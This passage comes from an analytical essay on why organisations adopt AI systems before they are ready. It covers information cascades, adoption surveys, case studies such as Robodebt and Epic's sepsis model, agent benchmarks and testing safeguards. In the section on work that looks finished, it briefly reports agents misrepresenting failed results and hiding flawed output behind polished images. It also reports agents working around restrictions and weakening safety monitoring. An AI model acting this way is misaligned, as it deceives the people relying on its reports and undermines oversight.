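From C onwards, all the companies are in an informational cascade. They may run thousands of tests between them, but none of the results affects anyone's decision.

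If the system is actually worse, A wrongly adopts it 40% of the time. B then follows 70% of the time, because there is a 40% chance that its test is also wrong and a 30% chance that its test is right but the coin toss goes against it. Both therefore adopt in 28% of cases. By the same reasoning, both reject in 48%. In the remaining 24% they split, their results cancel out, and C and D start again as if they were A and B. The wrong cascade therefore wins with probability 28 / (28 + 48), or about 37%. The general formula for ending up in the right cascade, when each test is right with probability *p*, is

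p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

which gives 63% for *p* = 0.6.

A company that ignored everyone else would be wrong 40% of the time, so copying is slightly better for each company. But if 101 companies published their results and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 2% of the time. The loss occurs because companies see each other's decisions but not the evidence behind them.

By the same arithmetic, 37% of cascades end in rejection when the system is better than the human process. Cascades can therefore explain why organisations adopt too late as well as too early.

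A respected early adopter can make the result worse. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later survey of the theory, describes a hypothetical case in which everyone knows A's test is slightly more accurate than their own. B and everyone else then copy A whatever their own tests show, so the whole industry depends on a single test. The survey mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which stopped the junior judges from following the senior ones.

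Real companies learn more than the model assumes. They talk to each other, hire each other's staff and find out whether a system works by using it. The model also predicts that cascades are fragile. Everyone in a cascade knows that it started from very little evidence, so one good public test can break it.

That prediction fits poorly with the later history of computer-aided detection. Fenton's first study, published in 2007, was far more informative than anything a clinic could have learned by itself. Yet use kept rising, and by 2015 it had passed 90% of American mammograms, according to the Los Angeles Times article *High-tech mammogram tool doesn't boost cancer detection, study shows* (2015). Clinics may have copied each other in the early years, but a cascade can't easily explain why they kept using the tool after the study.

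### Evidence that firms copy each other's AI

Direct evidence that organisations imitate each other when adopting AI is still limited, although it has improved. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers tell firms what their competitors are doing.

*Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) used a European Central Bank survey of 3,316 firms in 12 EU countries. Each firm guessed how many similar firms had invested in AI, and a random half then saw the real figures. On average, firms had underestimated the share in their own country by 14 percentage points. Those that saw the real figures planned to put 10.1% of their investment over the next year into AI, compared with 8.3% for the others. Each one-point increase in the percentage of domestic competitors a firm expected to invest raised its own planned AI share by 0.57 percentage points. Beliefs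 about firms in Germany, France and Italy had no significant effect.

A similar experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms had a different result. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) found that information about competitors made firms 6.7 percentage points more likely to plan to use robots, but had no significant effect on their plans for AI. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

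Both experiments measured plans. *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff) measured behaviour, following German firms for a year after telling them about AI's productivity gains or about adoption in their industry. Adoption rose in firms where the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. But much of that rise may have come from firms learning that AI can be useful, which is a good reason to adopt it.

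Fear of falling behind is common too. In IBM's 2025 survey, 64% of chief executives said it drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value, up from 51% who agreed with a similar statement in IBM (2024). IBM sells AI, and the question covered technology in general, so I wouldn't rely much on the exact figures.

People may also feel safer doing what others do. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked people in Britain to imagine being a new consultant whose report had disappointed a client. Participants expected to feel more regret if they had used AI than if they had asked a senior analyst, but the difference was smaller when using AI was normal at the firm. A manager might likewise expect to regret a failed AI purchase less if every competitor had made the same purchase.

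None of this shows firms copying a system worse than what they had. The European firms might have been right to invest more. Most of them had underestimated what their competitors were doing, and this had apparently held them back, because accurate information sped up adoption.

### Mistaken beliefs about performance

If organisations adopt a worse system because they think it is better, they should drop or fix it once they learn the truth. Most of the cases involve a mistaken belief. The developers thought they were faster, Commonwealth Bank thought it needed 45 fewer people, and Ford thought its software could work with less help from experienced engineers.

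The sepsis model is the best-measured example. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three outside studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65, well below Epic's own figures. The results varied widely between hospitals, so even an accurate average would have misled many buyers. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

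Robodebt is the clearest counterexample. Officials did overestimate the savings, but they kept going despite a comparison showing that averaging gave different debts, legal advice against it, and later a series of warnings. Something other than a lack of information must explain why they continued, and why they put so little effort into finding out how many of the debts were wrong.

### Losses that fall on someone else

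An organisation that doesn't pay for its errors has little reason to stop making them. It is likely to keep the system after learning about the errors, and to change course when it starts to bear the losses itself. Robodebt fits this closely. Claimants complained for years, but the government stopped relying on averaging alone only after claimants had challenged it in court.

Externalised costs also help to explain mistaken beliefs. A proper test costs money, and an organisation gains less from running one if other people bear the consequences of the errors it would reveal. For example, an official who never checks a random sample of debts can honestly say that there is no evidence of a problem. This makes externalised costs and mistaken beliefs hard to separate as explanations in practice.

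But organisations also adopt bad systems when they bear much of the loss themselves. The factories lost output, and Ford paid heavily for its defects, though automated checks were only part of its quality problem. Making an organisation pay for its errors gives it a reason to look for them, but it may still fail to find them.

### Payment and bundling by a third party

If outside money or convenient packaging drives adoption, use should follow the payment and depend little on performance. Computer-aided detection is the best example in the table, because it spread only after Medicare paid for it. Diana Buist, a researcher on the 2015 study, told the Los Angeles Times that it had "taken off without adequate analysis of the harms and benefits".

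Epic's sepsis model, which came free with its records software, fits too. A free product doesn't need to be very good to seem worth trying. The model's main burden on a hospital is the time staff spend on false alerts, which doesn't appear on an invoice.

Payment wasn't the only reason for clinics to adopt computer-aided detection after 2002, so several explanations overlap. Use kept rising after 2007, which suggests that neither an honest mistake nor a cascade fully explains adoption, but this rise is consistent with both payment and legal caution.

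Outside payment is a strong explanation for medicine, where a third party often pays. It plays no comparable part in the other seven cases and explains little about Ford.

### People who can leave and people who can't

Unlike a company, a benefit agency doesn't lose customers when its system works badly, and it can compel people to pay. If Klarna wrongly demanded $2,000 from a customer, it would risk losing the customer and probably have to explain itself to a regulator. When the Australian department made similar demands, it counted the debts as a success.

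The two companies with customer service bots changed course faster than the two benefit agencies, but it isn't clear that losing customers had much to do with it. Commonwealth Bank reversed its cuts because its staff had a union and a tribunal to complain to. Klarna's managers were listening to customers' calls, which suggests complaints mattered, but Klarna hasn't shown that the bot drove anyone away.

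Customers also have to be able to recognise a bad result. A patient can choose another clinic, but she can't tell whether the software made her radiologist miss a cancer. A car buyer may not discover a design fault for five years. Companies get little warning from competition in such cases, which may be one reason computer-aided detection and Ford's quality problems lasted as long as they did.

Public agencies do have one advantage, because courts, auditors and inquiries can force them to open their files. This usually happens late, but it led to refunds in Michigan and Australia and produced much better evidence than Klarna or Ford has published.

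### Ranking the explanations

Mistaken belief ranks first because it plays some part in at least six of the nine cases, including most of those where the organisation bore much of the loss. However, it does little to explain why the mistake lasts. Losses borne by others rank second because they explain this best, especially at the benefit agencies. Payment and bundling rank third. They apply mainly to the two medical cases, but the timing of Medicare's payments makes the evidence for them unusually good.

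Lower cost comes fourth. It was a common motive, but only Klarna clearly got the saving it expected. Where the saving never appeared, a mistaken belief explains the decision better. Investment in later gains comes fifth, with some support from the factories. Imitation comes last because, although it affects firms' plans, there is no good evidence that it caused any of the nine decisions.

The order depends partly on which failures become public. Wrongly accusing hundreds of thousands of claimants is likely to lead to a public inquiry, so cases of externalised loss are probably over-represented. A company that buys a system because its rival did is unlikely to record that reason, and a court is unlikely to ask about it. Imitation may therefore matter more than it appears to in these nine cases.

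## What this predicts about the readiness of AI agents at rollout

Mistaken beliefs and losses that fall on outsiders explain most of the nine cases, and both problems are likely to be worse with AI agents. Agents carry out many steps by themselves and can use tools such as email or a company database. Klarna's bot mostly answered questions, and the customer could read the answer. An agent handling a complaint might look up the order, decide who was at fault, send a refund and close the case, and its manager may see only that the case is closed.

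### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. Its chance of completing a 50-step task correctly is 0.99^50, or about 60%. At 95% a step, the chance is 8%. To complete 95% of such tasks, the agent would have to get about 99.9% of its steps right. A buyer who watches a five-step demonstration would see little sign of this, because the 99% agent completes five steps correctly 95% of the time.

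This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. But an agent that writes a program can run it, see it crash and try again. If the agent catches and fixes four out of five of its mistakes, only 0.2% of its steps stay wrong, and it completes 90% of the tasks.

Errors tend to cluster. Suppose an agent does 50-step tasks, making no mistakes in nine out of ten and getting 10% of the steps wrong in the tenth. Its average accuracy is 99% per step, but it completes about 90% of its tasks and almost always fails the rest. People also make mistakes over 50 steps, so a buyer should compare the agent with people on whole tasks.

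Recovering from a mistake depends on noticing it and being able to undo it. A crashed program is hard to miss, but a refund to the wrong customer may look just like a correct one, and an agent can't take back an email it has sent.

### Work that looks finished

The research group Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other AI models. The agent set the limit on the models' output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the agent then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, which someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed.

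The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, had to design a bathroom in 3D and supply realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture. A client would have had to open the 3D file to see the flaws.

Mollick (2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*) thinks Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, comes close to matching most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. It still falls well behind people in some areas, but he finds these weaknesses harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

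Some agents also finish a task by going beyond their instructions. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The same month, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Neither company's account gives a failure rate, but a test that counts only finished tasks could score such runs as successes.

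### Gans's bridge

Even an accurate test score can lead buyers to expect too much. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) compares an AI system to a bridge whose pylons are the tasks the system can do. Between the pylons, the system has to guess from the nearest tasks it can do, and the wider the gap, the worse it performs.

Suppose a bridge has alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing it spends 2 of every 10 metres on a short span and 8 on a long one, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who can safely cross spans of up to 6 metres on average would accept this bridge if given the 5-metre figure, but should refuse it because the average they would experience is 6.8. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

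In the full model, tasks lie along a line. At a distance *d* into a gap of length *X*, the system's expected squared error is *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*. This is zero at either end, largest in the middle, and *X*/6 on average. A benchmark that gives every gap equal weight therefore measures an error of *m*/6, where *m* is the average gap. A user whose tasks fall evenly along the line lands in long gaps more often and experiences an average error of

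*m*(1 + CV²) / 6

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. The bridge has an average span of 5 metres and a standard deviation of 3 metres, so CV is 0.6 and the multiplier is 1.36, and 5 metres becomes 6.8. If the system's strong points lie at random along the line, CV is 1, and users encounter twice the error the benchmark shows.

Let *q* be the largest average error at which the system is still worth using. Gans's own buyer knows the experienced error and adopts only if it is no higher than *q*. A buyer who relies on the benchmark instead will adopt a system that isn't worth using whenever

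*m*/6 ≤ *q* < *m*(1 + CV²)/6

In the over-adoption range, a system looks worth buying on the benchmark but loses money in use. For example, suppose a perfect system would be worth $1 a task, and the value falls steadily as the error rises, reaching zero at an error of 1.5. The benchmark shows an error of 1, so the buyer expects to gain 33 cents a task. The real error is 2, so the buyer loses 33 cents a task.

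When a system improves, buyers still adopt too early, but for work where errors matter more. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the multiplier is still 1.36, so the over-adoption range moves from 5–6.8 metres to 2.5–3.4 metres. A buyer who can tolerate 6 metres was wrong to adopt the old system but would be right to adopt the new one, while one who can tolerate only 3 metres would have refused the old system and now adopts too early.

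Uneven reliability can also make organisations too cautious. Someone who knows which tasks a system handles reliably can gain from using it for those tasks, even if it performs poorly on average. An organisation that rejects the system because of its worst failures gives up that gain. But Gans also shows that learning where a system is reliable can be slow.

The model is theoretical and assumes that correct answers drift randomly from one task to the next, that the system makes the best possible guess between known points, and that losses are proportional to squared error. The over-adoption range also requires a buyer who must use the system for everything or nothing and can't see which tasks are risky.

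The most doubtful assumption is that benchmarks give each gap equal weight while users' tasks fall evenly along the line. Developers have good reason to train their systems on the most popular tasks, and people who write benchmarks often look for difficult ones. Users might then spend more time in the short gaps than the benchmark does, and buyers who trusted the score would adopt too late. Gans's argument shows how an average can mislead buyers, but whether they adopt too early or too late depends on the benchmark and their own work.

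### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compares AI agents with people on paid work, using 240 projects mostly bought from freelancers, in fields including architecture, video, product design and data analysis. Half the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. The agents received the same brief and files as the professional, and human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's.

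| Date | Best agent | Projects completed to the professional's standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8%, first reported as 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave the July score as 16.1%. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, that figure covered only 218 projects because American export controls had interrupted the test. The current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives 15.8%. The November score comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which lists the company's Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

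Part of the rise came from changes to the agents' setup rather than better models. The spending limit per project rose from $30 at launch to $50 by July, or $150 for Fable 5, and by then a second agent criticised each piece of work before the first submitted it. A buyer could make the same changes, so the gain is still real.

The failures have also become less obvious. Many early failures involved missing files, videos that stopped too soon or work that looked childish. By July, Fable 5 could design a ring that looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs around the stone were crude on close inspection.

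The best agent still fails about 59% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. This comparison favours people because the researchers kept only projects that a professional had completed successfully. Real freelancers sometimes miss deadlines or do poor work, so agents are probably closer to the ordinary human process than the scores suggest. But the index leaves out work that involves talking to clients, such as customer service, where many companies are trying to use agents. Epoch AI says in its benchmark reviews that there is not enough information to judge the index's quality.

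An agent that usually fails can still be worth trying if somebody checks its work. The average project cost $633. If an attempt costs $150 and a person takes over whenever it fails, then, ignoring the cost of checking, the agent pays for itself if it succeeds more than 24% of the time. Fable 5 fell short of that in July. Fable 5.2 would exceed it if its attempts cost no more and it did equally well on cheap and expensive projects. On the median project, which cost $200, an agent would have to succeed 75% of the time. Without a check, a company using Fable 5.2 would send clients 59 unacceptable projects out of every 100, so the agent's value to the company depends largely on keeping the checker.

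In the index, the Center for AI Safety also found that agents did no worse on projects that take people longer. This is evidence against the simple version of compounding, in which every extra step adds the same risk. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Hours of human work are only a rough guide to the number of steps an agent takes, but this pattern looks more like Gans's uneven spans than 50 equally risky steps.

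### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested agents on work its staff do, such as designing charts and planning research, and graded them as it would grade an employee. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it. They also warn that the models may have met the easier requirements first, so the last 35% could take more than a third of the total effort.

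In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although a buyer comparing them on Epoch's index of benchmark results would have seen almost no difference. The test is small and reflects the taste of one demanding employer. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, so they might have been good enough for an organisation with lower standards.

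The choice of model matters even more in a simulation of nine-hour workdays. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. But Fable 5.2 is also slow and expensive, averaging 45 minutes and $26.54 a task on one set of benchmarks, according to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). A company that answers customers in real time would probably choose a faster, cheaper model, and may get much worse results than it expected from the headlines.

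### What companies say about withdrawing agents

Sinch, which sells messaging and other communications services to businesses, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in 10 countries and found that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after launching it (*Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*). The most common trigger was exposure of customer data, followed by invented answers or damage to the brand. In 16% of cases the company couldn't work out what had gone wrong.

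The 74% is the share of companies that withdrew at least one agent, not the share of agents that failed. A company that launched ten agents and withdrew one counts the same as a company that gave up on agents completely. In the same survey, 62% of enterprises had agents in production. If both figures describe the same group, at least 36% had withdrawn an agent and had one running when they answered. The figures also don't compare the agents with the people who did the work before, who may have exposed customer data too.

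Sinch sells communications infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in the answers. It found that satisfaction with such infrastructure predicted success better than spending or the quality of a company's controls.

Among companies with the most mature controls, the share that had withdrawn an agent was higher, at 81%. Sinch's chief product officer, Daniel Morris, thinks this is because they notice failures sooner. That is plausible, and it would mean other companies have similar problems they haven't found. But companies with better controls may also run more agents, which would give them more chances to withdraw one.

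Gartner predicted in 2025 that organisations would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. Many of the cancelled projects could be small trials that never replaced anyone, so even if the forecast proves accurate, it wouldn't show that organisations had adopted agents too early.

### Predictions that could fail

Organisations are most likely to deploy agents too early where finished tasks are easy to count, bad results are hard to spot, and others bear most of the harm. Insurance claims, debt collection, benefit decisions and the screening of job applicants fit this description. Programming fits it less well because tests expose many bad changes and the company usually suffers from its own faulty code. This prediction is wrong if audits over the next few years find that agents compare as well with people in claims handling as they do in programming.

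Organisations will probably also overstate how well their agents perform, either by counting closed cases or by using one AI to grade another. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. It was far too lenient on newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.3%. It did rank the models in roughly the right order, so a company could use such a judge to choose between agents, but not to decide whether one is ready. In Epoch's November test, models preferred their own output to better work by people. Human reviewers who check a random sample of an agent's cases should therefore find a much higher failure rate than the organisation reports. The prediction fails if the two rates are usually within a few percentage points of each other.

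Most retreats will probably be partial and quiet. An organisation might keep the agent, stop it from sending money or messages without approval, and hire people under a new job title to check its work. Klarna and Ford both kept their software and added people. Public agencies will probably retreat more slowly, and often only after a court or an auditor intervenes. The prediction of partial retreats will also be wrong if most organisations that change their minds remove their agents completely within a few months.

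### The case that markets punish unready systems

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect fewer premature rollouts than this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that businesses have good reason to hold back unreliable systems because they lose money, and that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In November 2026, they and Rishi Bommasani argued that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capability.

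A lot of evidence supports their view. Epoch began to automate its basic charts only after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try, and it kept people on the tasks the models failed. Commonwealth Bank quickly reversed its job cuts, and few of the customer service leaders in Gartner's survey had reduced staff because of AI. Even the Sinch survey partly supports their view, since it describes companies switching off agents that caused trouble.

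The argument is weaker where the organisation doesn't bear the loss or can't see it. This was the case with Robodebt, computer-aided detection and Epic's first sepsis model, which were all adopted despite the high stakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about most business uses of agents, such as writing code, preparing internal reports and paying suppliers, because the company bears most of the consequences of its own mistakes there. They could also be right that AI spreads slowly overall, even if a few large organisations roll out agents too early. A single scheme, Robodebt, harmed hundreds of thousands of people.

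### The case that any inferiority will be brief

Another objection is that agents are improving too quickly for a bad start to matter. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, doubling about every three months. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) calls this pace striking but warns against projecting it to 2030. One more doubling would take the score to 83%, and a second would exceed the maximum of 100%. On Epoch's tasks, Anthropic's leading model scored 65% in October and 82% in November. METR's trials of coding assistants also suggest that a tool can go from slowing people down to speeding them up in less than a year.

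This is a good reason to retest a rejected agent soon, but a weak reason to adopt one that is still worse than the existing process. Suppose an agent loses $3 a case for six months, then gains $2 a case after an update. At a steady number of cases, an organisation that adopts it now needs nine months after the update to recover its losses. An organisation that waits for the update gains the same $2 a case without the earlier loss. Adopting early is worthwhile only if the organisation learns something in those six months that it couldn't have learned from a small trial. That can happen when adoption requires reorganising the work, as it does in a factory.

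Organisations may also respond to improvement by giving agents harder work. Each weakness could then be brief, as the optimists expect, while agents are always doing some newer and riskier task worse than people would. And organisations don't always install improvements, as the continued use of Epic's original sepsis model shows.

### What would settle the disagreement

None of the evidence so far compares ordinary rollouts with the processes they replaced. The Remote Labor Index uses selected professionals, Epoch uses its own standards, and the Sinch survey counts withdrawals.

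A better study would choose a random sample of agent rollouts before launch. Graders would score human and agent work on the same kinds of cases, without knowing which was which, every few months for two or three years. The researchers would also record who bore the consequences of the errors and whether the organisation had moved the agent to harder tasks.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most agents would match the process they replace at launch, and organisations would soon withdraw or fix the rest. If agents improve quickly enough that any shortfall is brief, many would start out worse but catch up within months, including those whose errors harm people outside the organisation. If agents follow the pattern of the nine cases, underperformance would last longest where other people bear the loss, and organisations would often be unaware of it until the researchers showed them the results.

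## Safeguards: testing against the incumbent, keeping a way back, and making adopters bear the cost

Organisations that misjudge a system need better evidence about it, but when other people bear the harm from its errors, organisations also need a reason to act on that evidence. A proper test might have changed many hospitals' minds about Epic's first sepsis model. Robodebt went ahead despite a poor test result, so testing alone couldn't have stopped it.

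| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the incumbent process | Mistaken beliefs about performance | Staff time, and delay if the system is good | Small organisations have too few cases |
| Gradual rollout and fallback capacity | Mistakes that are expensive to undo | Wages for people the software could replace | Skills fade without practice |
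| Liability and appeals | Losses that fall on outsiders | Legal costs, and caution about useful systems | Few people sue or appeal |
| Contracts paid by outcome | Payment for use, whatever the results | Measurement and negotiation | Sellers aim at the measure |
| Consultation with staff | Failures that managers can't see | Time | Staff have jobs to protect |
| Human review of outputs | Errors in individual cases | Reviewers' wages | Reviewers miss many errors |

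### The human baseline

An organisation can't tell whether an AI system's 6% error rate is bad until it knows how often its own staff get the same cases wrong. To find out, it can take a random sample of finished cases and ask experts to decide them again without seeing the original answers. The sample should reflect the whole existing process, including any supervisor who normally catches mistakes.

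Before they see any data, managers should choose the main measure and the result that would stop the project. Otherwise, someone who wants the system can pick whichever measure makes it look best. Repeated testing also makes false positives more likely. If two processes are equally good, a single test at the usual 5% level will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. Testing after each fifth of the data, and stopping at the first significant result, raises that to about 14%. Using fewer checks, or a stricter threshold at each one, reduces this risk.

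In parallel running, staff and software handle the same cases, and the organisation compares the results before it relies on the software. Staff shouldn't see the software's answers, because they might copy them. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish mammography study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used roughly this method. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score passed a preset level, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The software could add a case for discussion but couldn't dismiss one, so patients were fairly safe even if it performed poorly.

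### How many cases a test needs

Suppose staff get 4% of cases wrong and the software gets 6% wrong. If each process handles a separate random set of cases, the number needed in each set is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With 6% and 4%, the answer is about 1,860 cases per set, or 3,720 in total. Telling 5% from 4% would take about 6,740 per set, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases.

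Parallel running needs fewer cases because each one tests both processes. If their errors are unrelated, about 1,870 cases are enough in total. The number falls further if staff and software tend to fail on the same difficult cases. For example, if both are wrong in 3% of cases, the software alone in another 3%, and staff alone in 1%, about 780 cases are enough.

If each decision is a yes or no, experts have to review only the cases where staff and software disagree, about 30 of the 780. When staff and software agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases don't affect the difference between their error rates. Reviewing only the disagreements can't reveal mistakes that both make, so the organisation still needs a separate check for those.

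An office with 100,000 cases a year would handle 780 cases in about three days. One with 400 cases a month would need two months, or more than nine months for the version with separate sets. Small organisations could pool their cases and publish the results, which would give later buyers a better guide than a list of adopters.

Even a test of 1,860 cases would probably miss a disaster that happens once in 10,000 cases. An organisation would need to see about 30,000 cases without such a disaster to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000. Restricting what the system can do is usually easier, for example by capping the refunds it can pay without approval.

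### Non-inferiority and the MASAI trial

Many buyers would be happy with a system that is about as good as their staff and cheaper. An ordinary significance test is a poor way to check for this, because it may find no significant difference simply because it included too few cases. A non-inferiority trial starts by setting a margin, which is the largest acceptable drop in performance. The new process passes only if the results rule out a larger drop, so a trial with too few cases is likely to end in a fail.

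MASAI, a Swedish trial, tested mammography AI in this way against standard European practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to one process or the other in 2021 and 2022. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones.

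The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. The AI process would fail if the trial couldn't rule out a rate more than 20% higher than under the existing process. The cancer counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

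| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The AI process passed because 1.18 is just below the limit of 1.20. The trial doesn't establish a reduction in interval cancers, though ecancer describes the result as a 12% reduction, because the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. An 18% rise would mean about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

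The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant but is hard to interpret. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, yet their group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening might have caught some of the additional cancers in time, and others might never have harmed anyone. Later screening rounds should help show how many were worth finding early.

The AI also cut the number of readings radiologists had to do by 44%. For a health service short of radiologists, that is a strong result even if the cancer figures are only as good as before. Gommers said the result doesn't support replacing radiologists, because at least one still read every mammogram. The trial was also limited to experienced radiologists, one AI system and one type of mammography machine.

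The researchers checked for harm before the trial ended. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but it was good evidence that detection hadn't fallen. American clinics had no comparable trial when they adopted computer-aided detection.

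### Keeping a way back

A gradual rollout limits the damage if a test was wrong or never took place. An organisation can start with one office or one type of case, and have the software recommend decisions before letting it make them. The organisation should also delay job cuts until it has results, which Commonwealth Bank failed to do.

Keeping some of the old staff for longer insures against the system failing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten experienced people cost $600,000 a year and rebuilding the team from nothing would cost $3 million. Keeping them for the first year is worthwhile if the system has more than a 20% chance of failing in that year, assuming the ten could restore the old process by themselves.

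But people can lose skills while still employed. In research published in 2018 and 2023, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm that stopped using software for managing fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. Its accountants found that they no longer fully understood work the software had done for years. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss while the software was running. This is only one firm, but its experience suggests that an organisation can't tell whether it could manage without a system just by counting staff.

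Hiring freezes can cause the same problem more slowly. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that companies which stop training juniors lose their future experts, while the software's output hides the loss. The argument is plausible, but the paper synthesises other research and doesn't measure how often this happens.

An organisation can keep sending a small random share of cases to people, which keeps staff in practice and provides a fresh human baseline every few months. If it handles 100,000 cases a year and software saves $5 a case, sending 4% of them (4,000 cases) to people costs $20,000 a year out of a possible $500,000 in savings. If the software is better, the customers whose cases go to people get worse service, so the share should shrink as evidence in the software's favour builds up. Staff may also resist, as METR found when developers refused to work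 without AI.

In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), researchers at the bank Santander's AI lab, try to turn such concerns into a score. They rate each job on four risks: lost know-how, weaker resilience, regulation and damage to trust. A score of 0.70 or more on any of them rules out full automation. The weights come from the lab's own judgement. In one example, a loan-approval job scores 0.61 on resilience risk and passes that check even though it has no manual fallback.

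### What a withdrawn system leaves behind

Switching a system off doesn't undo its decisions. A false fraud label may stay in a person's file and influence the next official who reads it, or become training data for the replacement system. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses its title as the name for such lasting effects, which also include lost skills, altered routines and damaged trust.

The best-documented example comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority used a self-learning program between 2013 and 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and the government resigned over this in January 2021. Later that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

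There is much less evidence from companies. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that had learned to mark down women's CVs, but Frimpong found no public account of whether the tool had changed how the company's recruiters judged applicants. He proposes that organisations preserve a record of the system's decisions, review what went wrong, correct the harm and name someone who remains responsible after the shutdown. An organisation could plan most of this before launch, when it is still easy to decide which records to keep.

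### Liability and appeals

In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a grandmother's death, that customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

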